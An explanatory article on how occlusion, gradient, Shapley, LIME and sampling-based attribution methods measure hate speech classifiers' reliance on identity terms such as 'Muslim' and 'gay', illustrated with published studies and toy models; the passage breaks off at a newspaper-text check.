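# Occlusion-based attribution as a measure of how far text classifiers rely on identity terms

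## Why text classifiers flag harmless mentions of social groups

A hate speech classifier is a program that labels a piece of text "hate" or "not hate". A toxicity classifier works the same way but covers a broader category of text. *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification* (Dixon, Li and colleagues, 2017) defines a toxic comment as one that is rude or unreasonable enough to drive people out of a discussion. Online platforms use such classifiers to remove posts or to decide which posts a human moderator looks at first.

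Many of these classifiers wrongly give high scores to harmless sentences that mention a social group. Dixon and colleagues at Google's Jigsaw unit found that early versions of their own classifier rated "I am a gay man" as highly toxic. *Disentangling Hate Across Target Identities* (2024) describes work by Park and colleagues (2018), who found a classifier that labelled "You are a good woman" as sexist.

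Identity terms are words that name a social group, such as "gay", "Muslim" and "women". One common way to check whether a classifier flags harmless text because of an identity term is occlusion, which means hiding the term, running the classifier again and measuring how far its score falls. Researchers often take a large fall as evidence that the classifier is biased against the group. Whether they are right depends partly on how the classifier computes its score and partly on what they mean by bias.

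### From text to label

Developers build a classifier by collecting posts, paying people to label each one, and running a training procedure that adjusts the numbers inside the program until its outputs match the labels. How the classifier treats the word "gay" depends on the text it was trained on, because nobody writes a rule for that word.

Before any of this, software splits the text into tokens. The University of Washington's *Tokenization* lecture describes one standard method, byte-pair encoding, which starts from single characters, merges the most frequent neighbouring pair into a new token, and repeats until the vocabulary reaches a chosen size. A common word usually ends up as one token and a rare word as several, so hiding an uncommon identity term can mean hiding three or four tokens at once. After the split, the classifier turns each token into a vector, a list of several hundred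 numbers that are also set during training.

Much of the research on attribution and bias uses BERT or one of its relatives. BERT is an encoder, a network that turns a whole sentence into vectors, and Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, explain that it gets its general knowledge of language by guessing hidden words from the words on both sides. Developers then train it further on labelled posts. Kennedy, Jin and colleagues (2020), in *Contextualizing Hate Speech Classifiers with Post-hoc Explanation*, describe the last steps for hate speech. A special marker token goes in front of the sentence, the network's layers mix information between all the tokens, and the marker's final vector feeds a small layer with two raw outputs, one for "hate" and one for "not hate". The hate score s is the difference between them:

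s = output for "hate" − output for "not hate"

A standard formula converts it into a probability:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−s))

The classifier labels a text "hate" when p exceeds a threshold, often 0.5, which corresponds to a hate score s of zero. The same change in s changes p less when p is near 0 or 1. A drop in s from 4 to 2 lowers p from 0.98 to 0.88 and leaves the label unchanged, while an equal drop from 1 to −1 lowers p from 0.73 to 0.27 and changes the label. The size of the drop in the hate score therefore doesn't show whether the label depended on the hidden word.

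A large language model, a network that learns to predict the next token across huge amounts of text, can do the same job with a written prompt instead of special training. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) prints a prompt that contains a definition of hate speech, a tweet and an instruction to answer 1 for hate speech or 0 for anything else. The model's probabilities for "1" and "0" can then serve as the encoder's two outputs would. These models can have the problem too. *Same Sentence, Different Construct* (2026) reports errors that appear or disappear depending on which group is named in an otherwise identical sentence.

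### Where the skew comes from

Hateful posts are rare. *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues, 2026) estimates that, on average across eight languages, 0.29% of tweets on one day in September 2022 were hateful, based on 540,000 tweets labeled by trained native speakers. At that rate, a developer who labels 10,000 random tweets would find about 29 hateful ones, too few to train on.

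Abusive content probably makes up less than 1% of ordinary online talk, so dataset builders search for it. They use keywords that tend to turn up in abuse, or they collect posts from places with an unusually high rate of it, such as the social network Gab and the white supremacist forum Stormfront. As a result, abusive content averages 36.7% across the 63 training datasets that *Directions in Abusive Language Training Data* (2020) reviews.

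This way of collecting posts changes which words appear with which labels. A keyword search for abuse of Jews returns the abusive posts but misses most of the harmless mentions. Wiegand, Ruppenhofer and Kleinbauer (2019), in *Detection of Abusive Language*, found that none of six widely cited datasets was a pure random sample. In one of them, almost 80% of the 256 mentions of "Jew" were in abusive posts.

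This problem isn't limited to identity terms. Another of the six datasets contained many sexist tweets about women as football commentators, so "football" and "sport" appeared almost exclusively in tweets labeled abusive. Wiegand and colleagues trained a classifier on this dataset and ran it on 500 new tweets that mentioned football or sport. The classifier flagged 70% of them, but the researchers checked by hand and found that at most 5% of the 500 were abusive. The same mechanism leads classifiers to flag harmless mentions of "gay" and "Muslim".

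Better sampling would not remove the whole skew, because people attack some groups more than others. *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (Borkan, Dixon and colleagues, 2019) describes a set of 1.8 million comments from online forums that people labeled for toxicity, with a subset also labeled for the groups mentioned. Raters judged 8.00% of all comments toxic, compared with 28.38% of those that mentioned homosexual people and 13.68% of those that mentioned women. A classifier that raises its score at the word "gay" is therefore reflecting a real pattern in online comments, but it also raises the scores of harmless comments that contain the word.

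### The Wikipedia experiment

Dixon and colleagues gave the first systematic account of the fault. They trained a classifier on 127,820 comments from Wikipedia's Talk pages, where editors discuss articles. The classifier was a convolutional network, an older design than BERT that picks up short patterns of words. They listed 51 identity terms and compared how often each appeared in toxic comments and in comments overall.

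| Identity term | Share of toxic comments containing it | Share of all comments containing it |
|---|---|---|
| gay | 3% | 0.5% |
| homosexual | 0.8% | 0.2% |
| queer | 0.30% | 0.06% |
| muslim | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| white | 0.9% | 0.7% |
| black | 0.7% | 0.6% |
| atheist | 0.09% | 0.10% |
| heterosexual | 0.02% | 0.03% |

The skew varies widely between terms. "Gay" is six times as common in toxic comments as overall, while "atheist" and "heterosexual" are slightly rarer there. About 9.6% of the comments in the held-out sample were toxic, so by Bayes' rule the chance that a comment containing "gay" is toxic is roughly 0.03 × 0.096 / 0.005, or 58%. A classifier that relied on this word alone would be right more often than wrong in calling such comments toxic. With few harmless examples to counter that shortcut, training is unlikely to remove it.

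An ordinary test set hides the problem because it comes from the same source as the training data and has the same skew. Dixon and colleagues therefore wrote sentence templates with a gap for the identity term. Some were harmless ("I am a ___ person, ask me anything") and some were toxic ("I hate all ___"). Filling the gaps gave 77,000 test sentences, half of them toxic. Every term appears in the same sentences, so if the classifier does worse on one term than on another, the term itself must be the cause.

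To compare terms they used two error rates. The false positive rate is the share of harmless texts that the classifier flags. The false negative rate is the share of toxic texts that it lets through. These errors hurt different people: as *Perturbation Sensitivity Analysis to Detect Unintended Model Biases* (2019) points out, some writers find themselves censored while some readers go without protection from harassment. Dixon and colleagues computed both rates for the whole template set and again for each term t, then added up the gaps:

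False positive equality difference = Σ over t of |FPR − FPR_t|

A sum of zero would mean that the classifier is equally likely to flag harmless sentences whichever group they mention. The measure for false negatives has the same form.

The researchers compared three versions of the classifier, training each ten times. The first was the original. For the second, they added 4,620 harmless passages from Wikipedia articles containing the skewed identity terms, until the share of toxic examples for those terms matched the overall share. They balanced short and long comments separately because toxic comments tend to be short. For the third, a control, they added 4,620 passages picked at random.

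The false positive equality difference was 74.13 for the original classifier, 77.72 for the control and 52.94 for the rebalanced version. A single run over 51 terms could not produce a sum above 51, so these totals apparently pool all ten runs. If so, a term's false positive rate differed from the overall rate by about 15 percentage points on average in the original classifier and by about 10 points after rebalancing. The control makes this good evidence about the cause, because extra data alone did not reduce the difference, while the same amount of data chosen to correct the skew removed a good part of it, though far from all.

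Overall accuracy barely reflected any of this. Dixon and colleagues measured it by AUC, the chance that a random toxic comment scores higher than a random harmless one. On ordinary Wikipedia comments, AUC was 0.960 for the original classifier and 0.959 for the rebalanced version, so a developer who checked only AUC would have seen almost no difference between them.

Borkan and colleagues later compared two versions of Perspective, Jigsaw's public toxicity scoring service, from before and after this kind of rebalancing. They paired harmless template sentences containing a given identity term with toxic sentences from the rest of the test set, and measured how often the toxic sentence scored higher. For "homosexual", this rose from 43% of pairs, below the 50% expected by chance, to 91%. For "gay", it rose from 57% to 84%.

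When Borkan and colleagues compared only sentences containing "homosexual" with one another, even the older version ranked toxic above harmless in 98% of pairs. It used the rest of the sentence to tell them apart, but also gave sentences higher toxicity scores for containing the word. Attribution scores should therefore be read with the understanding that a classifier can rely heavily on an identity term and still use context.

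### Two meanings of fairness

Dixon and colleagues distinguish bias in a classifier from unfairness in how it is used. Suppose a classifier gives comments containing "gay" toxicity scores that are too high. If a website deletes high-scoring comments, this bias makes it harder to talk about gay people there. If the website instead holds every comment for review and starts with the highest scores, the same bias may get those comments published sooner, while everyone else's wait longer.

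Even within the classifier, "unfair" has two meanings. Group fairness concerns error rates over many texts: a classifier is fair in this sense if comments about Muslims and comments about Christians have the same false positive rate and the same false negative rate. Individual fairness concerns one text at a time: the prediction should stay the same when only the group changes. Wang, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Fairness and Explainability*, put a number on the individual kind. They take the probability of the predicted class for the original text, swap in the other groups' identity terms, average the resulting probabilities and record the absolute difference:

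Individual unfairness = |p(original text) − average p(swapped texts)|

Say a classifier gives a sentence about a Muslim neighbour a 0.70 probability of being harmless, and the same sentence 0.90 with "Christian" and 0.86 with "Jewish". The swapped versions average 0.88, so the individual unfairness is 0.18.

Reducing individual unfairness does not always reduce group unfairness. Wang and colleagues directly targeted individual unfairness by training a BERT classifier on additional copies of its training texts with the identity terms swapped. For texts about Black and white people, average individual unfairness fell from 3.17 to 0.50 percentage points, but the gap between the two groups' false positive rates rose from 0.50 to 5.88 points. This can happen because real comments about different groups also differ in topic, dialect and the words around the identity term, and swapping one word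 leaves those differences in place. Dixon's templates hold everything else constant, so a gap in error rates between terms on those templates always reflects unequal treatment of otherwise identical sentences.

### From a falling score to a biased classifier

In a typical example of this fault, Kennedy and colleagues' BERT classifier flagged a *New York Times* sentence about ethnic hatred in Africa that contained the phrase "black against black". The researchers then used a refined form of occlusion to compute attribution scores, which are meant to measure how much each word contributed to a prediction. Identity terms scored near the top, so Kennedy and colleagues concluded that the classifiers were biased towards group identifiers. Wang and colleagues describe the general belief behind such work, which is that if explanations show that a model uses sensitive features, people can use them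 to find its biased predictions.

If hiding an identity term lowers a classifier's hate score, the classifier relies on that term, but it is not necessarily biased against the group. Testing for group fairness requires correct labels and a large number of texts, and testing for individual fairness requires the same text with another group substituted. Occlusion instead compares a sentence with a copy in which the term is hidden. If two sentences differ only in that one contains "Muslim" and the other "Christian", hiding those words makes them identical. If the hate score then falls by 2 in both cases, the full sentences must have had the same score, so the classifier treated the two groups exactly alike even though it relied on both words.

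## How occlusion and gradient methods score a word

A word's occlusion score is the hate score of the full text x minus the hate score of the same text with the word hidden:

occlusion score = s(x) − s(x without the word)

A positive score means that the word pushed this text towards "hate", and a negative score means that it pushed the text away.

Two toy classifiers illustrate the arithmetic. Their outputs depend only on two variables, H and M. H is 1 if the text contains a hostile verb such as "hate", and 0 otherwise. M is 1 if the text contains an identity term such as "Muslims", and 0 otherwise.

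Model A: s = −3 + H + 2M + 3HM

Model B: s = −3 + H + 5M

"I hate Muslims" gets a hate score of 3 from both models. Without "Muslims", H is still 1 but M is 0, so both scores fall to −2. The identity term's occlusion score is therefore 5 in both models.

The models nevertheless use the term differently. In Model B it always adds 5. In Model A it adds 2 by itself and another 3 when a hostile verb is present, which statisticians call an interaction. Model A gives the harmless sentence "Muslims live here" a score of −1 and labels it "not hate", while Model B gives it 2 and labels it "hate". Occluding the term in "I hate Muslims" doesn't reveal that only Model B flags harmless mentions, because the term's occlusion score there is 5 in both models. The difference appears in the harmless sentence, where the term's score is 2 in Model A and 5 in Model B.

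### Where the method comes from

Harbecke (2021), in *Explaining Natural Language Processing Classifiers with Occlusion and Language Modeling*, traces occlusion to a 2008 paper by Robnik-Šikonja and Kononenko, who compared a classifier's predictions with and without one feature of the input. Zeiler and Fergus applied the idea to images in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013). To test whether an image classifier finds the object or relies on the background, they moved a grey square across the picture and recorded how the output changed. People who study hate speech classifiers similarly worry that a classifier may rely on a group's name instead of finding the hostile content.

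In *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure* (2016), Li, Monroe and Jurafsky erased words from sentences in film reviews and measured the effect on neural networks that judged whether each sentence was positive or negative. A word's score differs from sentence to sentence, so they averaged it over all the test sentences that contained the word. The same method can give one score for "Muslim" or "gay", but that score depends on which sentences are in the test set. In Model A, "Muslims" would average near 5 on a test set full of hateful sentences and near 2 on one full of harmless sentences.

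### Choices that change the score

The formula does not specify what "without the word" means. Deleting a word moves all the later words one place to the left and often breaks the grammar. Replacing it keeps the other words where they were. The replacement can be a padding token (the filler used to bring short texts up to a fixed length), a vector of zeros, or a special token such as BERT's mask, which stood in for hidden words during BERT's original training. Some refined versions fill the gap with plausible words from a language model, or average over many surrounding contexts.

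The way a word is removed can greatly affect its score. Harbecke and Alt (2020), in *Considering Likelihood in NLP Classification Explanations with Occlusion and Language Modeling*, scored the words of a short film review that called a film "forced, familiar and thoroughly condescending". Their classifier, a relative of BERT, correctly labeled it negative. When they deleted one word at a time, the largest drop in the probability of "negative" was 1, meaning that removing a single word took the probability from near 1 to near 0. When they instead replaced each word with a token for unknown words, the largest drop was only 0.35. This is one sentence, but it shows that a cut-off for a "large" score under one version of occlusion may not suit another.

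The user also chooses whether to compare hate scores or probabilities, which matters because equal drops in the hate score can change the probability by very different amounts. Li and colleagues used a third scale, the change in the correct label's log-likelihood (the logarithm of its probability) divided by the original log-likelihood. On this scale, a word whose removal halves the probability scores about 69 if the probability started at 0.99, but about 1.4 if it started at 0.6. One of their networks gave "masterpiece" a score of 104, which may reflect the network's confidence as much as the word's importance.

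Some researchers measure the probability of the label the classifier predicted instead of the probability of "hate", which can reverse the sign of a word's score. Suppose a classifier gives a harmless sentence a 0.4 probability of being hateful, and hiding "gay" lowers this to 0.1. The word scores 0.3 for "hate". But the classifier predicted "not hate", whose probability rose from 0.6 to 0.9, so the word scores −0.3 for that label. A reader who doesn't know which label the score refers to could conclude that "gay" made the sentence look less hateful to the classifier.

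Taking the absolute value avoids this confusion but loses the direction. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, object to absolute values because they hide the difference between evidence for a label and evidence against it. Negative scores can be informative. In Li and colleagues' experiment, "bonehead" scored −0.82 in a review that praised "the smartest bonehead comedy of the summer", because the network recognised the praise better without that word. With absolute values, an identity term that makes a text look less hateful to the classifier, with a score of −5, would be indistinguishable from one that makes it look more hateful, with a score of 5.

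Finally, the user decides how much to hide at once. Ancona and colleagues found that the size of the grey patch changed which parts of an image a classifier appeared to rely on, and only the larger patches picked out the main subject. With text, the unit can be a token, a word or a phrase. In the toy example, hiding "hate Muslims" as one phrase lowers Model A's score by 6, although hiding the two words separately lowers it by 5 and 4. Li and colleagues trained a second system to find the smallest set of words whose removal changes the label. A researcher who scores a phrase such as "black against black" has to decide whether to hide one mention of "black" or both.

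### Cost and current use

Occlusion needs n + 1 runs of the classifier for a text of n words, one on the full text and one for each word, with that word hidden. It uses only the classifier's output, so a researcher can apply it to a commercial service without access to the model's internals.

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Explanations for User Trust in Enterprise NLP Systems*, chose occlusion for this reason. They scored words in film reviews and news articles by deleting them one at a time, using six classifiers: BERT, its relative RoBERTa, and four large language models from the Qwen and Llama families. They then altered the texts slightly, with typos, reordered words and synonyms, for example, and checked whether the same word still had the highest score. The top word changed in 47% of cases for BERT and RoBERTa, and in 12.5% of cases for the large language models. The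 figure for BERT and RoBERTa was almost the same when they counted only cases where the predicted label stayed the same. The large models had at least 50 times as many parameters, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of size from that of design. These results are still a good reason not to draw conclusions from a single sentence, especially with BERT.

Researchers have also extended occlusion to models that write text instead of choosing a label. *Long-Horizon Agent Trajectory Attribution* (2026) applies it to multi-step AI agents by removing one part of the agent's record and measuring the drop in the average log-probability of the tokens in a later action. In *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models*, Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues (2026) take the logarithm of the ratio between a response's probability given the full prompt and its probability when one prompt token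 is unknown. One run per token takes a lot of computation with long prompts, so *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* (2026) gives an algorithm that estimates all the scores together and calculates only a few exactly.

### Gradients

A gradient measures how fast an output changes when an input number changes slightly. Because a word itself can't be changed slightly, software calculates how the hate score responds to each number in the word's vector. The calculation starts at the output and works back through the network's layers. One forward and one backward pass cover every word in the text, so this method takes much less computation than occlusion, but the researcher needs access to the model's internals.

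Let x_ik be the k-th number in the vector for word i, and let ∂s/∂x_ik be the gradient of the hate score with respect to that number. The simplest score adds up the sizes of the gradients:

gradient score of word i = Σ over k of |∂s/∂x_ik|

This score is never negative, so it has the same drawback as other absolute values. A second method keeps the signs and multiplies each gradient by the number itself:

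gradient × input score of word i = Σ over k of x_ik × ∂s/∂x_ik

Ancona and colleagues use an investment example to explain why the gradient is multiplied by the input. Someone puts $100,000 into an investment that returns 1.05 times the stake and $1,000 into one that returns 10 times the stake. The gradients are 1.05 and 10, so an extra dollar would return far more in the second investment. But the gradient × input scores are $105,000 and $10,000, the amounts the two investments contributed to the final capital. The gradient is useful for deciding what to change, while gradient × input estimates how much each part contributed to the result, which is usually what a researcher wants to know about an identity term already in the sentence.

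Gradient × input assumes that the slope at the full text holds all the way down to zero. Networks bend, so this can be badly wrong. If the output has levelled off, a word that made a large difference can have a gradient of zero. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, therefore introduced integrated gradients, which average the gradient along a straight path from a blank baseline b to the real input x:

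integrated gradients score of word i = Σ over k of (x_ik − b_ik) × ∫ from 0 to 1 of ∂s/∂x_ik at the point b + α(x − b), dα

Here α is the fraction of the path covered. For text, Sundararajan and colleagues set every number in the baseline to zero. Software approximates the integral by averaging the gradient at a series of points. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points usually bring the result within 5% of the integral. The scores of all the words must add up to s(x) − s(b), which is called completeness, so users can check whether they used enough points.

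The toy models show the difference if H and M can take any value between 0 and 1. In Model A, the gradient for the identity term is 2 + 3H. In the full sentence, H and M are both 1, so the gradient and gradient × input are both 5. Integrated gradients start from a text where H and M are both 0 and raise them together to 1. The gradient for the identity term rises steadily from 2 to 5, averaging 3.5. The gradient for the verb is 1 + 3M, which rises from 1 to 4 and averages 2.5.

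*Jacobian Scopes* (Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues, 2026) proposes several new gradient methods for large language models. Two of them beat established gradient methods in 10 of 12 combinations of model and dataset, on a test that removes tokens and measures the effect. Removing tokens is a form of occlusion, so such a test can show that one gradient method is a better substitute for occlusion than another, but not that either is better than occlusion.

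### Why occlusion scores can add up to too much

In Model A, hiding "hate" lowers the hate score from 3 to −1, so the verb's occlusion score is 4. The identity term's occlusion score is 5, and the two add up to 9. But an empty text has a hate score of −3, so the two words together raise the hate score by only 6.

The extra 3 comes from the interaction, 3HM. Removing either word eliminates 3HM, so occlusion counts it in full in both the verb's score and the identity term's score. Model B has no interaction, so its occlusion scores of 5 and 1 add up to exactly 6. In a real classifier, an effect that depends on four words together would appear in full in all four scores.

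Ancona and colleagues give a formula that connects occlusion to gradients. When the hidden word is replaced with a vector of zeros, occlusion, like integrated gradients, amounts to averaging a gradient along a path. In occlusion, only the hidden word moves from zero to its real value, while the other words keep their real values throughout. For the identity term in Model A, H therefore stays at 1 and the gradient stays at 5. In integrated gradients, all the words move together, so each gets only part of the credit for their joint effect.

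Occlusion can also understate how much a classifier relies on a word. Štrumbelj and Kononenko (2010), in *An Efficient Explanation of Individual Classifications using Game Theory*, use the logical expression "1 OR 1", which is true if at least one of its parts is 1. Hiding either part alone leaves the expression true, so both get an occlusion score of zero, although together they make it true. Similarly, if a sentence contains both "gay" and "homosexual" and either word is enough for the classifier to flag it, both could score zero. A researcher who hid them only one at a time would then miss the classifier's reliance on them.

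### Shapley values and LIME

Štrumbelj and Kononenko's answer was to borrow the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a group's earnings among its members. Imagine adding the words to an empty text one at a time and recording how much the hate score changes at each step. A word's Shapley value is its average change over every possible order. With N for the set of all n words and S for the words already present, the formula is:

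Shapley value of word i = Σ over all S without i of [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ s(S with i) − s(S) ]

The factorial weight is the share of orders in which exactly the words in S come before word i. In Model A, the two words can be added in two orders. If "Muslims" comes first, it raises the score from −3 to −1, a change of 2. If it comes after "hate", it raises the score from −2 to 3, a change of 5. The average is 3.5, and the same calculation gives 2.5 for "hate".

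Štrumbelj and Kononenko prove that this is the same as dividing every interaction equally among the words involved. The identity term's score is its own 2 plus half of the 3 it shares with the verb. The scores therefore add up to the total change of 6. In the "1 OR 1" example, someone who knew neither part would give the answer a 3/4 probability of being true, so the two parts together explain the remaining 1/4, and each gets 1/8 instead of zero.

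Shapley values and integrated gradients agree on Model A, but they can differ. Sundararajan and colleagues consider a function that returns the smaller of two numbers, with inputs of 1 and 3 and a baseline of zero. Integrated gradients assign the whole result to the first input, because it is the smaller one at every point on the path from the baseline. Shapley values assign half to each input, because the result stays at zero until both are present. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that the choice between the two answers is somewhat subjective.

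Exact Shapley values are expensive, since a text of 20 words has more than a million subsets. In practice researchers sample some of them. LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced, also works from a sample. It makes many copies of a text with random words removed, runs the classifier on each copy z, and fits a simple model g in which every word adds a fixed amount. The fit minimises:

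Σ over copies z of π(z) × (f(z) − g(z))² + Ω(g)

f(z) is the classifier's output, and π(z) is a weight that is larger for copies closer to the original text. Ω(g) is a penalty that limits how many words the simple model g may use. The fixed amounts in g are the attribution scores.

Ribeiro and colleagues used LIME on a classifier that sorted newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism" with 94% accuracy, and found that the classifier relied on words such as "Posting", from the post headers. The word appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the "Atheism" class. This is one of the better arguments for attribution scores, because the accuracy figure did not reveal the problem. The case was also easy to interpret because "Posting" has nothing to do with either belief, whereas a group's name can be relevant to whether a sentence attacks that group.

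LIME's scores depend on the weights. Suppose that for "I hate Muslims" the full text has a weight of 1, the copies with one of the two words missing have 0.5 each, and the copy with both missing has 0.1. The best fit to Model A then gives the identity term 4.4 and the verb 3.4. Equal weights would give 3.5 and 2.5, while a weight close to zero for the copy with both words missing would bring the scores close to occlusion's 5 and 4. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, worked out which weights make the LIME fit return exact Shapley values. For a copy that keeps k of the n words, and with no penalty Ω, the weight is:

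π = (n − 1) / [ (number of ways to choose k words from n) × k × (n − k) ]

The weight is infinite for the full text and the empty one, so the simple model must match the classifier exactly on both. Lundberg and Lee named their family of Shapley-based scores SHAP.

For "I hate Muslims", the methods with signed scores give these results, with the LIME row using the unequal weights above:

| Method | Model A: identity term | Model A: verb | Model A: sum | Model B: identity term | Model B: verb | Model B: sum |
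|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | 5 | 4 | 9 | 5 | 1 | 6 |
| Gradient × input | 5 | 4 | 9 | 5 | 1 | 6 |
| Integrated gradients | 3.5 | 2.5 | 6 | 5 | 1 | 6 |
| Shapley values | 3.5 | 2.5 | 6 | 5 | 1 | 6 |
| LIME | 4.4 | 3.4 | 7.8 | 5 | 1 | 6 |

The methods all agree on Model B because it is linear, meaning each word adds a fixed amount whatever the other words are. Ancona and colleagues prove that occlusion, gradient × input and integrated gradients always agree on linear models. They also prove that on other models none of the three can give scores that add up correctly for every possible group of words. One of their text classifiers, a very shallow network for film reviews, behaved almost linearly, and the methods gave nearly the same scores. A classifier like BERT mixes information between all the tokens, so there is little reason to expect the methods to agree as closely on it.

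Occlusion's double counting is a problem for someone who wants to divide the hate score among the words. Occlusion is still correct about the identity term by itself, since hiding "Muslims" does lower Model A's score by 5. Ancona and colleagues compared occlusion with integrated gradients by removing pixels from an image of a handwritten digit in order of their scores under each method. Removing the pixels that occlusion ranked highest had the larger effect at first, but after about 20 pixels, following the integrated gradients ranking had the larger effect. They concluded that occlusion better describes each feature by itself, and integrated gradients better describe features acting together.

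In the table, Shapley values and integrated gradients give the identity term a lower score in Model A than in Model B, but they don't distinguish such classifiers in general. A third classifier, s = −3 + 2.5H + 3.5M, also gives "I hate Muslims" a hate score of 3, and its Shapley values and integrated gradients are the same as Model A's, 3.5 for the identity term and 2.5 for the verb. But it gives "Muslims live here" a score of 0.5 and labels it "hate".

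## The view that a large score on an identity term reveals bias

Hiding "Muslims" in one hateful sentence gave the same score for two toy classifiers, only one of which flags harmless mentions of the word. Researchers who use attribution to look for bias therefore tend to measure a term's effect across many sentences. If the term raises the hate score almost regardless of the words around it, they conclude that the classifier is oversensitive to the group's name and will flag harmless text. Kennedy and colleagues argued for this view in detail in their 2020 study of BERT classifiers and checked it against newspaper text.

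Cindy Wang (2018) used occlusion on a hate speech classifier before Kennedy and colleagues did. According to *Understanding and Interpreting the Impact of User Context in Hate Speech Detection* (Mosca, Wich and Groh, 2021), Wang adapted several explanation methods from computer vision to a classifier trained on tweets. Wang used occlusion to highlight the words that mattered most for a single prediction, and a different method to find the words that mattered across the whole dataset. A claim of bias is usually about the whole dataset, so Kennedy and colleagues needed a version of occlusion that measures a word's general effect.

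### Averaging over contexts

They chose Sampling and Occlusion (SOC), which Jin, Wei and colleagues (2019) developed in *Towards Hierarchical Importance Attribution* to show how neural networks combine words into phrases. One of the paper's examples is the phrase "not interesting" in a film review. Hiding "interesting" makes the phrase less negative, so plain occlusion gives the word a negative score, as if it were a criticism. Jin and colleagues wanted to measure what the combination adds by subtracting the scores of the two words from the score of the whole phrase. This only works if the score for "interesting" doesn't already include the effect of "not", so they wanted a context-independent score, one that stays the same when the neighbouring words change.

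The simplest way to get such a score is to give the classifier the word by itself. To show the risk, Jin and colleagues trained a network on film reviews with correct labels and on single words with reversed labels. The network classified reviews as accurately as before, but its outputs for single words now tended to point the wrong way. SOC avoids this problem by keeping the word inside a longer text and varying its surroundings. The user chooses the number of neighbouring words to replace, N, and the number of samples, K. The algorithm then works as follows:

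1. A language model replaces the N words around the scored word with plausible alternatives, given the scored word and the rest of the sentence.
2. The classifier computes the hate score of the new text.
3. The algorithm replaces the scored word with padding tokens, keeps the new surroundings, and runs the classifier again.
4. It repeats these steps until it has K samples, and averages the drops.

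As a formula:

SOC score of word w = (1/K) × Σ over k from 1 to K of [ s(w in context k) − s(blank in context k) ]

For "very" in "The film is very interesting", the language model might produce "The film was very long" in one sample and "The film seems very funny" in another. Jin and colleagues found that their results improved with more samples and, up to a point, with a wider window. Kennedy and colleagues set both N and K to 20, so each word needed 40 runs of the classifier. In a short post, a window of 20 words can cover the whole text, and the score then reflects the word much more than that particular post. This suits the purpose of SOC, which Kennedy and colleagues describe on their project page as measuring how group identifiers "alone" contribute to predictions.

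Averaging over sampled contexts can distinguish the two toy classifiers. If a share q of the contexts contains a hostile verb, the identity term's SOC score is 2 + 3q in Model A and always 5 in Model B.

| Share of sampled contexts with a hostile verb | SOC score in Model A | SOC score in Model B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 5 |
| Half | 3.5 | 5 |
| 80% | 4.4 | 5 |
| All | 5 | 5 |

Plain occlusion gives "Muslims" in "I hate Muslims" a score of 5 for both classifiers. SOC separates the classifiers on the same sentence when half of the contexts generated by the language model are hostile, but it also gives 5 for both when all of them are. SOC's result therefore depends on what the language model writes around the term, and so on the text that model was trained on.

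Jin and colleagues trained their language model on the classifier's own training data, which is a drawback for hate speech. If most mentions of a group in that data are abusive, as Wiegand and colleagues found for "Jew" in one dataset, the language model will mostly generate abuse around the group's name. The term would then score nearly as high in a classifier like Model A as in Model B. A language model trained on newspapers would probably distinguish the two models much better.

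### How well SOC describes a word's general effect

Jin and colleagues tested SOC mainly on sentiment, using a BERT classifier that labeled sentences from film reviews as positive or negative with 92% accuracy. They also trained a linear model and correlated its word weights with each method's scores for BERT. The correlation was 0.63 for SOC and 0.22 for plain occlusion. When they averaged each word's scores over the test sentences, the correlation for plain occlusion was still only 0.29.

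SOC's advantage over plain occlusion was smaller in other tests. On the same reviews with an LSTM, an older type of network, the correlations were 0.72 for SOC and 0.65 for plain occlusion. With BERT on a different task, identifying relations such as "sibling" between people named in a sentence, they were 0.80 and 0.76.

The design of this comparison favours SOC. A linear model's weights ignore context, so scores that also ignore context have an advantage. If BERT's response to "interesting" changes after "not", a method that captures this change accurately will correlate less well with the linear weights. Jin and colleagues also compared scores for whole phrases with people's ratings of how positive those phrases were, and SOC reached 0.66 against 0.41 for plain occlusion. But agreement with people doesn't establish what the network does. The results are reasonable evidence that SOC captures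 a word's overall tendency in a BERT sentiment classifier, and weaker evidence that it explains any single prediction.

### The words that raised hate scores on Gab

Kennedy and colleagues trained their main classifiers on 24,353 posts from Gab, of which 2,027 were labeled "hate". Annotators gave a post this label if they judged that it degraded a group of people or called for violence. Because so few posts were hateful, the researchers weighted each hateful post ten times as heavily as a harmless one when training BERT. This weighting makes a classifier more likely to flag any post, so some of its false positives may have little to do with identity terms.

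They began with a linear classifier, whose weights are directly readable. They picked 25 identity terms by hand from the words with the highest weights for "hate". The list includes "muslim", "jews", "gay", "black", "white" and "women", and broader words such as "religion" and "race".

BERT has no such list of weights, so they used SOC. They scored the words in 1,586 test posts, averaged the scores for each word and ranked more than 5,600 words by their averages. Five of the 25 terms were in the top 20: "jews" in 6th place, "islam" in 11th, "homosexuality" in 12th, "mexican" in 18th and "muslim" in 20th. "Mosques" and "muhammad" were also in the top 20. Nine other entries were slurs, or words that people often use as slurs, which a working hate speech classifier should react to. The high ranks of "muslim" and "jews" are more worrying because newspapers print those words every day.

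### The check on newspaper text

A ranking based on Gab posts can't show whether the classifier makes mistakes, because many Gab posts that mention Muslims are hateful. Kennedy and colleagues therefore collected 12,500 texts from the *New York Times*, about 500 for each of the 25 terms. The *Official code release for ACL 2020 paper Contextualizing Hate Speech Classifiers* includes one of them, a two-sentence passage about the branch of Islam dominant in Saudi Arabia. The researchers assumed that none of the texts was hate speech, except where the newspaper quoted someone, so they counted every text that a classifier flagged as a false positive.

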